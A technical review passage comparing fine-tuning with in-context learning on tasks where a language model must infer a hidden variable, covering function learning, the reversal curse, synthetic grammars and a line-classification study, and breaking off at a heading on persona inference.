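The Llama 3 results on this task suggest a difference between stating a value and using it. The researchers trained the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions on 384,000 documents, twelve times as many as they gave GPT-3.5. Both beat the baseline. The smaller model was better at stating the values, and the larger one was better at inserting them into text and choosing between words.

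### Functions

In one training document, the code applies a function named kwoats to −75 and prints −19. The function divides by four and rounds down, so −75 becomes −18.75 and then −19. None of the other eighteen functions gives −19 for this input, so a reader with the full list could identify the function from this document alone. The models didn't have the list, and "add 56" fits the document just as well. A second document, in which kwoats turns 22 into 5, would rule out "add 56".

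For a function of the form ax + b, two documents are enough to find a and b. If 10 gives 32 and −4 gives −10, the output rises by 42 while the input rises by 14, so a is 3 and b is 2. A few more pairs help avoid mistaking a rounded function for a straight line.

A few functions can be identified with certainty only from particular inputs. One of them returns true only if the input is at least 3. To be sure that the cut-off is exactly 3, a reader must see the outputs for both 2 and 3. Inputs ranged from −99 to 98, and 200 random inputs include both 2 and 3 only about 40% of the time. Without both outputs, an ideal reasoner would probably guess a round or common cut-off.

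The fine-tuned models saw each of the 198 possible inputs about 13 times for every function, which gave them a complete table of each function. 200 random documents would cover about 126 of those inputs if each gives an output of the function in question. The fine-tuned models had about 25 times as many relevant documents as the prompted model, but less than twice as many distinct input–output pairs. Most of their extra documents were repeats, which an ideal reasoner would ignore.

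To test whether the fine-tuned models could state a function, the researchers asked for a Python definition and ran it on a range of inputs. GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with those that both multiply and add. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define the similar function x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, as if it had learned that the function adds a small number but not which one. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why the two functions differed. Some errors came from the functions' arbitrary names. A name that began with "py" could lead the model to print the text Python displays for a function object, including a memory address, instead of a definition.

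These functions are so common in ordinary code that the model may only have had to recognise them. In another set of runs, the researchers used functions that add or subtract numbers of up to about 1,000. The fine-tuned models could still define functions such as x + 883, which few programmers will have written. The researchers didn't run the in-context comparison on this version.

Fine-tuned models could also work backwards from an output to a possible input, although every training document had given the input first. Combining functions was harder. The models beat the baseline by 20 percentage points on questions that required adding or subtracting the outputs of two functions, but by only 6 points on composition, which feeds the output of one function into another.

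On this task, the prompted model beat its baseline on every kind of question. Going from 10 to 100 documents slightly improved its predictions of outputs, but going to 200 had no further effect. Its scores on the test questions stayed about the same throughout.

It even did better than the fine-tuned models on composition, although the documents in its prompt showed only single functions. However, the fine-tuned models did poorly on composition.

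The prompted model probably didn't succeed mainly by copying answers from the prompt, because its scores on the test questions hardly changed between 10 and 200 documents. Suppose a question asks for the result of applying one function to 5 and a second function to the output. If the prompt has 100 documents about each function, it contains about 40% of the possible inputs for each, so both needed input-output pairs appear about one time in six. When they do, the model could look them up without working out what either function does. With ten documents in the prompt, this would almost never be possible.

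### Mixtures of functions

For each training file in the mixture task, the researchers chose two functions from a set of five, then picked one of the two at random for each document. A document begins with an instruction to map an input to an output, then gives three pairs. In one document, 76 becomes 75, 45 becomes 44 and −19 becomes −20, so the function is x − 1. In the next, −26 becomes −78, −96 becomes −288 and 93 becomes 279, so the function is 3x.

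Three pairs are almost always enough to identify any of these functions. A reasoner must also see both functions and conclude that there are no others. Ten documents include both with a probability of 99.8%. If there were a third, equally common function, ten documents would miss at least one of the three only about 5% of the time. An ideal reasoner would therefore have little to learn after the first ten or twenty documents.

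The training task here already involves in-context learning. After the first pair in a document, the model can identify which of the two functions is in use and apply it to the other two inputs. Only the first output requires the model to have learned which functions are possible, and the best it can do there is give each of the two candidate answers a probability of one half. The fine-tuned models learned this almost perfectly.

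They were much worse at saying what they had learned. The researchers listed all five functions and asked which ones could have been in use, and an answer counted only if it named both functions and no others. There are ten possible pairs, so naming a pair at random would score 10%. The fine-tuned models beat their baseline but did poorly in absolute terms. The researchers had raised even these scores by beginning each question with a training-style document whose outputs they had blanked out. The models also beat the baseline at saying how many functions there were and at giving the largest or smallest output that a given input could have.

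The prompted model also beat its baseline on most questions, but its scores fell as the prompts got longer. Even the shortest prompts contained nearly all the evidence needed, so the fall must come from how GPT-3.5 handled long prompts of this kind.

### Later models

On four of the tasks, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 with the same data and settings as GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was better at the training task only for cities, where its typical error fell from about 280 km to about 180 km. It was no better at predicting coin flips, parities or the outputs of mixed functions, yet it did better on the test questions for all of these tasks. The gain must have come from using or stating what it had learned rather than from fitting the training data more closely.

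The closest replication on a newer model covers only fine-tuning. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with public weights, on the city and function tasks. They used adapters, small sets of extra weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. The fine-tuned model showed almost no ability to answer the test questions when all of its layers (the successive stages of its computation) had adapters, but it often succeeded when only one layer had an adapter. Accuracy on the function 3x + 2 was high for adapters on many of the early and middle layers, while only layers 14 to 16 gave results clearly above zero for the hidden city of Tokyo.

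With the same model and task, the outcome depended on which weights training could change. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single adapter did as well or better because it was less prone to overfit the training data. Had they also tested a prompted model, this choice alone might have determined whether fine-tuning did better or worse than prompting.

A limited search found no repeat of the in-context learning tests with later models, longer prompts or chain of thought, apart from the GPT-4o run on the cities task. Longer prompts seem least likely to change the result, because the original prompts already contained enough evidence to answer most questions. Chain of thought could make more difference, especially on the parities task.

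## Reversed facts and syllogisms: where the prompt did better

In the 2024 experiment, most of the training documents didn't fit in GPT-3.5's short context window. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash accepts far longer prompts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put whole training sets into its prompt and also fine-tuned it on the same sets, so the two methods had much closer to equal data. The prompted model did better on most of their tests. But their documents state facts outright, and the tests require reversing or combining those facts, so the task differs from estimating a coin's bias.

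### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn to complete "B is" with A, a failure they named the reversal curse. For example, a person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", but language models often can't.

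The main experiment uses invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so that models can't know the facts from pretraining. For 30 celebrities, every training document gives the name before the description. For another 30, every document gives the description first. For a third group of 30, some documents use one order and some use the other. Each fact is paraphrased 30 times in each order it appears in, for a total of 3,600 documents.

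After fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 model could name the person or thing described 96.7% of the time if the description had come before the name in training. If the name had come first, the model completed the description correctly 50% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When tested in the opposite order from training, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%. The researchers also found that the correct name had become no more probable than a random name from the training file, across four model sizes with three runs of each. In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one, although no single difference was statistically significant.

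The training loss suggests why. Ignoring the connecting words, a document that gives name A and then description B costs

−log p(A) − log p(B | A).

Training on a sentence in which B follows A makes B more probable after A. Answering the reversed question requires a high p(A | B), which does not appear in the loss. An ideal reasoner that learned one direction would also learn the other, because p(A | B) = p(A) × p(B | A) / p(B). But a language model computes the two probabilities from different inputs, and the training procedure doesn't force them to agree. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation, in which each weight change depends only on predicting B from A, not on having to predict A from B later.

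If this is right, the problem should depend on the training objective, and some evidence suggests that it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns to fill in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal test, while Llama, which learns to predict the next token, scored 0%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that a diffusion language model, which uses the text on both sides of a gap, avoided the reversal curse at every training set size tested.

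Berglund and colleagues also noted briefly that a model can reverse a fact if the fact is in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues tested this systematically.

### Four datasets

| Dataset | A training example | Size | A test question | Score from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrities | Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" | 3,600 documents | Who directed "A Journey Through Time"? | 25% |
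| Nonsense comparisons | Femp are more dangerous than glon | 100 comparisons, each in 10 documents | Are glon less or more dangerous than femp? | 50% |
| Syllogisms | All glon are yomp. All troff are glon. | 69 documents | How are troff and yomp related? | 17% |
| Hierarchy | An article stating that gruds are a type of abmes | 110 categories in 2,200 documents | What do abmes include? | 25% |

The researchers gave the prompted model the documents joined end to end and told it to use them to answer the question. They generally trained the fine-tuned model for 200 to 1,000 weight updates, using 8 or 16 documents per update. They scored both models by comparing the probabilities of several possible answers, which they did not list in the prompt. Neither model wrote out any reasoning before answering.

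On the largest datasets, the researchers put only a random eighth of the fine-tuning documents in the prompt, because the documents repeated one another and very long prompts seemed to cause interference. This difference favours fine-tuning, as did the one in the GPT-3.5 experiment, but it should matter little for the celebrity facts. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, so a random eighth of the documents would still include at least one version of about 98% of the facts.

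### Celebrities

On the reversed celebrity facts, the prompted model scored close to 100% and the fine-tuned model close to zero. Guessing among the four names would score 25%, so the fine-tuned model must have been choosing wrong names systematically. Lampinen and colleagues found that it always preferred names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description. The correct names had only ever appeared at the start of a document. With three wrong names drawn at random, nearly every question would have included at least one that the model had learned to produce.

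The score near zero could therefore mean either that the model learned no link from the description to the name or that its preference for other names hid a weak one.

A follow-up with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helps separate these explanations. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, added training examples that asked for a random name from the dataset, so that the model practised producing every name. They then had it write answers freely. The fine-tuned model still failed, even with 16 attempts per question, while the prompted model again did best, so the preference for familiar answers can't be the whole explanation.

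The failure doesn't come from a lack of practice at reversing either. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on 20,000 relations among 1,000 invented entities, along with the reversed forms of 19,800 of them. The models scored close to zero on the 200 reversed forms they hadn't seen. They could recall the original facts, and they could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, but they couldn't reverse those facts from memory.

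### Nonsense comparisons and syllogisms

Prompting had a smaller advantage on the nonsense comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the invented words made a long prompt harder for the model to use. To check, they reran the prompted test with nonsense in place of the celebrities' names, and the model's score fell considerably.

The scoring may also have made the gap smaller. Each comparison question has only two possible answers, so a model that has learned nothing would still be right about half the time. On the celebrity questions, the fine-tuned model scored well below chance because it favored the wrong names, which left room for a gap of almost 100 percentage points. The difference between the two gaps is therefore a poor measure of how much harder one kind of reversal is than the other.

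In the syllogism test, there are six possible answers, which combine "all", "some" or "no" with the two orders of the nouns. The fine-tuned model did better than guessing, but the prompted model did much better. Some syllogisms require little logic. After training on "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z", a model might complete "all X include" with Z simply because the words are associated. With "some" in place of "all", the same association gives a wrong answer: some students are athletes and some athletes are pensioners, but it doesn't follow that any students are pensioners.

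Both statements in a syllogism were in the same training document, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to connect facts from separate documents, unlike in the older out-of-context tests with Pangolin and Latent AI. It still did worse than the prompted model.

### A hierarchy of invented categories

The largest test places the facts in a connected body of knowledge. The researchers started with 110 real categories of animals and objects, along with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with short invented words. Dogs became gruds, mammals became abmes, and "warm-blooded" became "rony". They wrote the facts up as encyclopedia-style articles of 4 to 20 sentences and added some question-and-answer examples. The wrong answers in the test were true of other categories, so a model couldn't reject them just because they sounded odd.

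Prompting helped a little on rephrased facts and much more on reversals and syllogisms. It helped very little on held-out categories, for which the training documents give only the parent category. If the only fact given about gruds is that they are abmes, the model has to infer everything else about them from the facts about abmes.

The missing seven-eighths of the documents could matter more here. Every necessary fact appears in at least one article, but a random eighth of the articles will usually leave out a fact that appears only once. Even a fact that appears in ten articles would be missing from the prompt about a quarter of the time. The researchers probably shortened this prompt, given the length of the articles. If so, some of the prompted model's errors may have come from missing evidence, which would make the small advantage on held-out categories hard to interpret.

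The fine-tuned model could reverse some facts in this test, unlike the facts about celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts provided an indirect route to the answer. A model that has learned that eagles and birds both have wings may connect eagles with birds without reversing the sentence "birds include eagles". *Latent learning* supports this explanation. In its experiments on a similar hierarchy, models without access to the training documents did fairly well on reversals when such associations were strong, and worse when the researchers weakened them.

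The outcome also depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version, did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some parts of the hierarchy test, including syllogisms. The researchers attribute this to small models being poor at in-context learning. They tested only Gemini models, though other researchers had already found both the reversal curse and successful reversals from a prompt in several models.

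### Adding the model's inferences to the training data

If a model can draw an inference from its prompt but not from its weights, a developer can prompt it to draw the inference and then train it on the result. Lampinen and colleagues did this in four steps.

1. They gave a language model one sentence or other short training example at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals. For example, from "trillips are taller than zax" it could infer that zax are shorter than trillips.
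2. They put the full training set in the prompt, followed by one document from it, and asked the model to work out what followed from that document in combination with the others.
3. They added the resulting text to the original training data. Where documents had several sentences, they usually split them into separate training examples.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the enlarged dataset and tested it with no documents in the prompt.

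Splitting the documents helped because when a document states a fact in one sentence and rephrases it in the next, the model can predict the second sentence from the first. The loss on the second sentence is then small, so training on it changes the weights very little. When the second sentence is a separate example, it is harder to predict, and the model learns more from it.

With the inferences added to its training data, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the prompted one on the celebrities and better on the nonsense comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the hierarchy questions. The added inferences contain no new evidence about the invented world, so an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from them. They help a language model because it is now trained directly on the reversed sentences.

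The method's main weakness is that its benefits may not extend beyond the inferences generated for training. Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two hierarchies but generated inferences for only one, and the method gave no measurable benefit on the other. They also think that some of its success on reversals came from the generated text containing the test questions almost exactly, so the model had learned particular reversed facts rather than how to reverse facts in general.

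Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried a narrower version of this idea earlier, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping pieces such as names intact. This greatly improved how well the models handled reversed facts, but reversing text doesn't produce the conclusions of syllogisms. Asking a model for inferences is more flexible, though someone still has to decide in advance which kinds to request.

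Another option is to put the relevant training document back in the prompt when a question arrives. In *Latent learning*, this let models answer reversed questions they had previously failed. The researchers chose the relevant document themselves and mixed it with irrelevant ones, so they did not have to solve the problem of finding it. The models also needed training documents that showed the same relation in both directions. Without those, accuracy on the new reversals was only about 12%.

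Chaudhry and colleagues instead taught the fine-tuned model to use chain of thought. They trained it on a few examples of useful reasoning, then rewarded it for correct answers. On syllogisms it did about as well as the prompted model, even on the hierarchy for which it had received no chain-of-thought training. On the celebrity reversals it learned to list names, recall the description of each, and stop when one matched. This search uses the facts only in the direction the model learned them. It raised the model's score well above zero, but the score stayed far below the prompted model's because the fine-tuned model often misjudged whether a name fitted or failed to think of the right one.

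### Stated facts and estimated values

All four datasets state the facts that the model needs. One document is enough to learn what Daphne Barrington directed, whereas estimating a coin's bias takes many flips. Good results on reversals and syllogisms therefore show that a model can rearrange stated facts, but not that it can infer a latent variable.

One exploratory experiment by Lampinen and colleagues comes closer to latent inference. They invented a transformation of mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on differentiation, and showed the model examples without stating the rules. In one example, 35ˣ · sin(x) becomes sin(x) · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep(x). They chose an unfamiliar transformation because *Connecting the Dots* had shown that a model can link a new name to something it already knows, such as Paris or x − 1.

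With few examples, the prompted model generally did better than the fine-tuned model. Its lead shrank as the number of examples grew, because the fine-tuned model's score rose while the prompted model's barely changed. The models only had to transform new expressions, including new combinations of familiar parts, and didn't have to state the rules.

In the 2024 function task, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could work backwards from an output to an input, which looks like an exception to the reversal curse. For example, if a function subtracts 1 and the output is −76, the input must be −75. *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein and colleagues, suggests this worked because the functions were simple rules rather than arbitrary links between new entities, and because the model already knew from pretraining how to invert such rules. No rule leads from the title of an invented work to its director's name, so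 a model that can't recall the name can't calculate it.

The runs with large constants support this explanation, because the models could also invert functions such as x + 883. Inputs in these runs ranged from −1,999 to 1,998. For a typical function, the documents that paired an input with an output covered only about 45% of these values. So many of the inversion questions would have been about pairs the model had never seen in such a document, even in the forward direction.

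Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could also match a definition to a function's name, which seems closer to the celebrity test. Asked which function adds 5 to its input, it chose the right name more often than its baseline. But the question listed five names, so the model could have recalled what each named function does, in the same direction as in training. Lampinen and colleagues kept the possible names out of the prompt, so their fine-tuned model had to recall the name from the description.

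## Grammars and a dividing line learned from equal examples

In two studies, researchers gave fine-tuning and prompting the same examples, so fine-tuning didn't have the extra evidence it had in the GPT-3.5 experiment. The examples also follow a hidden rule, unlike the stated facts about invented celebrities and categories. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses strings of symbols that obey a grammar, which is the latent variable. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of numbers, each labeled by which side of a line it falls on, and the latent variable is the line's angle. Fine-tuning did better on the grammars, and the two methods did about equally well on the line.

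### Strings from a hidden grammar

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings. The rules replace placeholders with other placeholders or with ordinary symbols, until only symbols remain. In a probabilistic grammar, each option also has a probability. Here is a small part of one grammar that Ghosh and colleagues used, with simpler names for the placeholders:

- W becomes Y Z X, or Z X Y
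- X becomes 3 1, or 1 2 3
- Y becomes 6 5, or 6 4 5
- Z becomes 9 8 7, or 8 7

Each option has a probability of one half. Starting from W, someone might choose Y Z X, then 6 5 for Y, 8 7 for Z and 3 1 for X, which gives 6 5 8 7 3 1. This string takes four choices, so its probability is 1/16, and this part of the grammar can produce 16 strings. The string 6 5 8 3 1 isn't one of them, because every 8 must be followed by a 7.

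The full grammar has more levels of rules above these, and its strings are 30 to 72 digits long. Multiplying the choices gives about 34 billion possible strings. The researchers trained on between 1 and 1,024 of them and tested on 1,024 others, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising the language. They built six languages by combining two grammars with three sets of symbols: digits, Latin letters, and rare tokens that the models had hardly seen in pretraining.

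The experiments used 18 openly available models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. None had been trained to follow instructions, and none received any. For in-context learning, the prompt listed the training strings with a separator, such as a semicolon, between them. Fine-tuning updated all of a model's weights over up to 50 passes through the same strings.

The researchers reported results for the best number of fine-tuning passes they tried and the best number of times to repeat the examples in the prompt, from 1 to 16. This slightly favours fine-tuning, because its result is the best of 50 noisy scores, while the prompting result is the best of only five. Repeating the examples in the prompt made the scores worse.

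### Telling valid strings from near misses

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the simplest comparison of the two routes, measuring each model's loss on new valid strings, is misleading. The loss depends on the text before a string as well as on how well the model has learned the grammar. The fine-tuned model receives only the test string, while the prompted model may receive thousands of tokens before it. If their losses differ, the cause could be the weights, the prompt or both.

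The loss can also fall without the model learning which strings are valid. With more examples, Mistral-7B's loss fell on both valid strings and slightly incorrect ones. A model that had only learned to expect digits would show the same pattern.

Their alternative is a discriminative test. To make an invalid string, they take a valid one, add, delete or replace one symbol at a random position, and use a parser to confirm that the result breaks the grammar. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

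Suppose one model has a loss of 1.0 on every valid string and 1.2 on every near miss, while another has a loss of 0.6 on both. The first model scores 1 and the second only 0.5, even though the second has the lower loss. If a prompt raises or lowers all of a model's losses by the same amount, the model's score doesn't change.

Raw loss is still useful when one model reads the same strings by both routes, because a lower loss then means better predictions. Chlon and Huang measure the value of data in bits for this reason. But raw loss doesn't show whether a model can tell valid strings from invalid ones.

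The discriminative test shows that a model has learned part of the grammar, but not necessarily all of it. In the digit grammar, any single edit that makes a string invalid also breaks one of the six short pieces at the lowest level, such as 6 5 or 1 2 3. A single training string contains all six pieces about 90% of the time. A model could therefore get a perfect score by learning these pieces, without learning how the higher rules arrange them.

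### Results on the grammars

Fine-tuning did better than prompting on the trained language for most models, and its lead grew with the number of example strings. With 512 strings, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Scores for the digit language also varied much less between model families after fine-tuning than with prompting.

| Model family | Fine-tuned: average over five training set sizes, from 1 to 1,024 strings | Prompted: up to 32 strings |
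| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns cover different numbers of examples, so the difference between them overstates fine-tuning's lead. The researchers limited the ranking of prompted models to 32 strings because some context windows hold few more than that. OPT's window of about 2,000 tokens, for example, holds roughly 40. When each model received the same number of strings by either method, prompting came close to fine-tuning for Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

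Longer prompts probably wouldn't have closed the gap for the other models. In a separate test, the researchers put up to 1,536 strings, or about 77,000 tokens, into the prompts of models with long context windows. Models such as Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving well before their windows were full. GPT-3.5's short window ruled out this kind of test in 2024. On this task, the result supports the claim that the problem was how the model used the evidence rather than how much it had.

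Model size made little difference to fine-tuning, but larger models were sometimes better at learning from the prompt. The largest model did best in the Qwen, Llama 2 and Pythia families, while a smaller model beat a larger one in each of the other four. Qwen-2.5-0.5B did better than Llama-3.1-8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. No model had more than 13 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how the largest current models would do.

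Prompting was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of symbols. With the same grammar, prompted Qwen-2.5-7B did worst when the strings used rare tokens, while fine-tuning gave similar results with all three sets of symbols. An ideal reasoner would do equally well with all three. The prompted model that Lampinen and colleagues tested had similar trouble with nonsense names.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning did about equally well when the researchers tested the models on altered versions of the language. The researchers changed between one and five of the lowest-level rules, for example by turning 1 2 3 into 1 3 2, and gave the models no examples of the new versions. Both methods did well only when a single rule was changed.

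It is hard to tell from this tie how well the models learned the latent variable by each method. A model that had learned the original grammar exactly would treat 1 3 2 as an error, so a low score on an altered language may mean that the model learned accurately. The two methods also didn't tie on ordinary text. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other, fine-tuning did better both on the kinds of text the models had trained on and on other kinds. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that Qwen-2.5-7B had seen MNLI in pretraining, because it did much better than the other models with both fine-tuning and in-context learning.

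They also checked whether the same strings were easy to predict for the fine-tuned and prompted versions of a model. The two versions' losses were positively correlated, but the correlation stayed below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The researchers conclude that the two versions come to learn the language differently as they learn it better.

Each valid digit string has a probability of 1/2²³ if it is one of the shorter strings and 1/2³⁶ if it is one of the longer ones, so an ideal reasoner's loss per digit depends only on the string's length. If both versions had learned these probabilities, their losses would be perfectly correlated. A falling correlation therefore means that at least one version was still predicting the strings imperfectly, even if it could tell valid ones from near misses.

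### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

Earlier studies comparing fine-tuning with prompting reached opposite conclusions. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this mostly to unequal conditions, saying that some researchers gave one method more examples or a larger model, and others trained for too few passes over the data. These explanations fit some of the studies better than others.

Much of the work before 2023 was affected by differences in model size. Researchers often compared prompted GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) with fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (350 million) and concluded that prompting generalised better to unfamiliar data. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) removed this difference by using the same OPT models for both methods, with 16 examples each and 40 passes of fine-tuning. It used two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows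 from another, and tested the models on sentence pairs designed to catch those that rely on shared words. Fine-tuning led by about 8 to 12 percentage points for the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, but the two methods were about equal at 30 billion.

Ghosh and colleagues accept that this study partly met their standards and object mainly to its measure of success. The objection seems weak. Mosbach and colleagues already compared right and wrong answers, since they counted the model as correct when it gave the right label a higher probability than the wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues used much the same rule in their own test on MNLI.

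Too little training is a more convincing explanation for the results in *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024). The paper used problems with a hidden shortcut. In the arithmetic task, the model had to evaluate expressions such as (1 + 6) + (−3 + 3) × (−1 − 3 + 9 − 5). The second bracket is always zero, so a model that has learned this does not need to compute what follows it. The other tasks had shortcuts in computer code, connections between cities and logical expressions.

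Prompting did better in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The amount of data can't explain this, because the prompt held at most 32 examples and the fine-tuning file held 1,600. All four exceptions were in arithmetic, where fine-tuning sometimes did much better. Qwen1.5-0.5B, for example, got 88% right after fine-tuning and 50% with prompting.

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned for one pass through the data, which gave 200 weight updates. They argue that more training would have helped little, because one model's accuracy levelled off after about 100 updates. But their training program also steadily shrank the updates, which tends to flatten the accuracy curve. In the grammar experiment, the best results typically came after 7.5 passes for Llama 2 and 37 for Llama 3, although each pass through those smaller files gave fewer updates. Some scores also suggest that the training went wrong.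 On logical expressions, fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of Qwen1.5-7B from 72% to 42%, which is worse than guessing between true and false.

Ghosh and colleagues also list *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) among the studies in which prompting did better than fine-tuning, but its results were more mixed. The task was to sort short texts, such as questions to a bank, into categories. With few examples, prompting usually did better than training a small set of added weights. On most of the datasets, however, the best results came from fine-tuning the whole model on far more examples than a prompt could hold.

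Bertsch and colleagues trained until performance stopped improving, so too few passes over the data can't explain prompting's advantage here. They suggest that fine-tuning needs more data when there are many categories. Their fine-tuned models used a special output layer with one score per category, and training had to adjust the layer for every category. On the dataset with the most categories, 151, fine-tuning never beat prompting with the same number of examples. The prompted model may also have done well by finding similar texts in its prompt and copying their labels, which doesn't require inferring a hidden rule.

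### Number pairs on either side of a line

Confavreux and colleagues, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, used examples that each consist of a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 and one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted on a square grid, a straight line separates the Baz points from the Rud points. The latent variable is a single number, the angle θ between this line and the axis for the first number.

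At θ = 45°, the label depends on which of the two numbers is larger. At 0° or 90°, it depends on only one of them. At other angles, such as 30°, both numbers matter, but not equally.

The researchers used the same examples in the same order for fine-tuning and in-context learning, up to 200 for each label. For every number of examples, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, then measured its accuracy on all 10,000 possible pairs. With Llama 3 8B, the two methods reached similar accuracy and improved at similar speeds. The model labelled nearly all the training examples correctly with both methods, though it was more confident after fine-tuning.

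The models may have learned different lines despite their similar accuracy. If the true line passes through the middle of the grid at 30°, a model that labels each pair only by which number is larger will still get about 89% of the pairs right.

The prompted model did lean towards this rule. When Confavreux and colleagues fitted a line to its answers, the angle was too large for a true value of 30° and too small for 60°, so both errors were towards 45°. The fine-tuned model had a weaker bias in the same direction. After 400 examples, an ideal reasoner that knew to look for a line through the middle would mislabel only about one pair in a thousand, so the evidence was strong enough to correct the bias.

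The prompted model also relied too much on individual numbers it had already seen. If its prompt labeled a pair containing 37 as Baz, it tended to give that label to other pairs with 37 in the same position. This works well when only one number matters, as at 0° and 90°, and the model was more accurate at those angles. It was also more accurate at 45°. Fine-tuning also did better at these three angles than at others.

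### When the order of the examples forms a pattern

The prompted model failed when the labels in its prompt alternated strictly between the two classes. It gave every pair it was asked to classify the next label in the pattern, regardless of the numbers, even if that pair had appeared in the prompt with the other label. This happened in all ten sets of examples tested. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

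Hundreds of labels would almost never alternate perfectly by chance, so the prompt contains strong evidence for two rules, one based on the numbers and one on the order of the labels. A reasoner that didn't know which rule the researchers intended could sensibly choose the second. Fine-tuning on separate documents avoids this ambiguity because the model can't see the previous label when it predicts the next one. Putting separate documents into one prompt can therefore add a pattern that training on them wouldn't teach.

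Order can matter in other ways too. Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping the examples by category reduced a prompted model's accuracy by 25.7 percentage points on one dataset with 1,169 examples, but randomly reordering the examples changed fewer answers in long prompts than in short ones.

### Differences inside the model

Confavreux and colleagues also looked at how the two versions of Llama 3 8B represented the number pairs internally. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for all 10,000 pairs at the last token of the question, just before the model gives a label, and measured how closely the activations for different pairs pointed in the same direction.

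The fine-tuned and prompted models had similar activations in the early layers. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's activations had collapsed into two groups, one for each label, that pointed in opposite directions. The prompted model kept more distinct activations for different pairs throughout. Its activations also separated pairs that were in the prompt from new ones, and pairs in the prompt had similar activations even when their labels differed.

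The collapse seems connected to learning the task, since it developed as performance improved. It kept growing after accuracy had levelled off. The researchers also found it in Qwen3-8B. Training only a small set of added weights made it milder, and keeping the final output weights fixed didn't prevent it.

They suggest that fine-tuning discards information that isn't needed for the labels, which might make a model worse at using what it has learned in other tasks. They did not test this, and they note that their evidence shows only a correlation between the internal differences and the errors. The experiment also measured activations only while the model was labelling pairs, and a model might represent the same numbers differently when answering another question about them.

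### Other models and the missing question

The main behavioural biases also appeared in other models, including Qwen3-8B and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Several of these newer or larger models were less accurate than Llama 3 8B or needed more examples. This partly reverses the ranking from the grammar experiment, where the closely related Llama-3.1-8B was one of the two worst models at learning from a prompt and a Qwen model was the best. How well a model infers one kind of hidden rule from its prompt may therefore poorly predict how well it infers another.

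The researchers also replaced the numbers with adjectives ranging from "abysmal" to "amazing", and tried a version with a boundary made from two lines. Prompted Llama 3 8B learned both tasks more slowly. With adjectives, its biases were still present but weaker.

Ghosh and colleagues measured the probabilities of strings, and Confavreux and colleagues calculated an angle from the model's labels. Both experiments therefore test the training task on new examples. Neither group asked a model to state the hidden rule or answer downstream questions.

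A model can do the training task well and still be bad at stating the latent variable, as fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was with mixed functions. So neither the grammar results nor the tie on the line can show whether fine-tuning is better for learning to state a latent variable. A direct test would be to ask both versions of Llama 3 8B which of the two numbers has more effect on the label. The answer is the second number for a line at 30° and the first for a line at 60°.

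## A persona inferred from scattered biographical facts

A persona is a character that a model can speak as. Suppose a set of short questions and answers gives the speaker's favourite music as Wagner and his birthplace as Austria, near the German border. Each answer fits many people, but enough such answers together fit only Adolf Hitler, whose identity is the latent variable. In experiments on personas, researchers ask the model for its name to see whether it has inferred the identity, and they can also check whether the inferred identity changes its answers on unrelated subjects.

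### Weird generalization from fine-tuning

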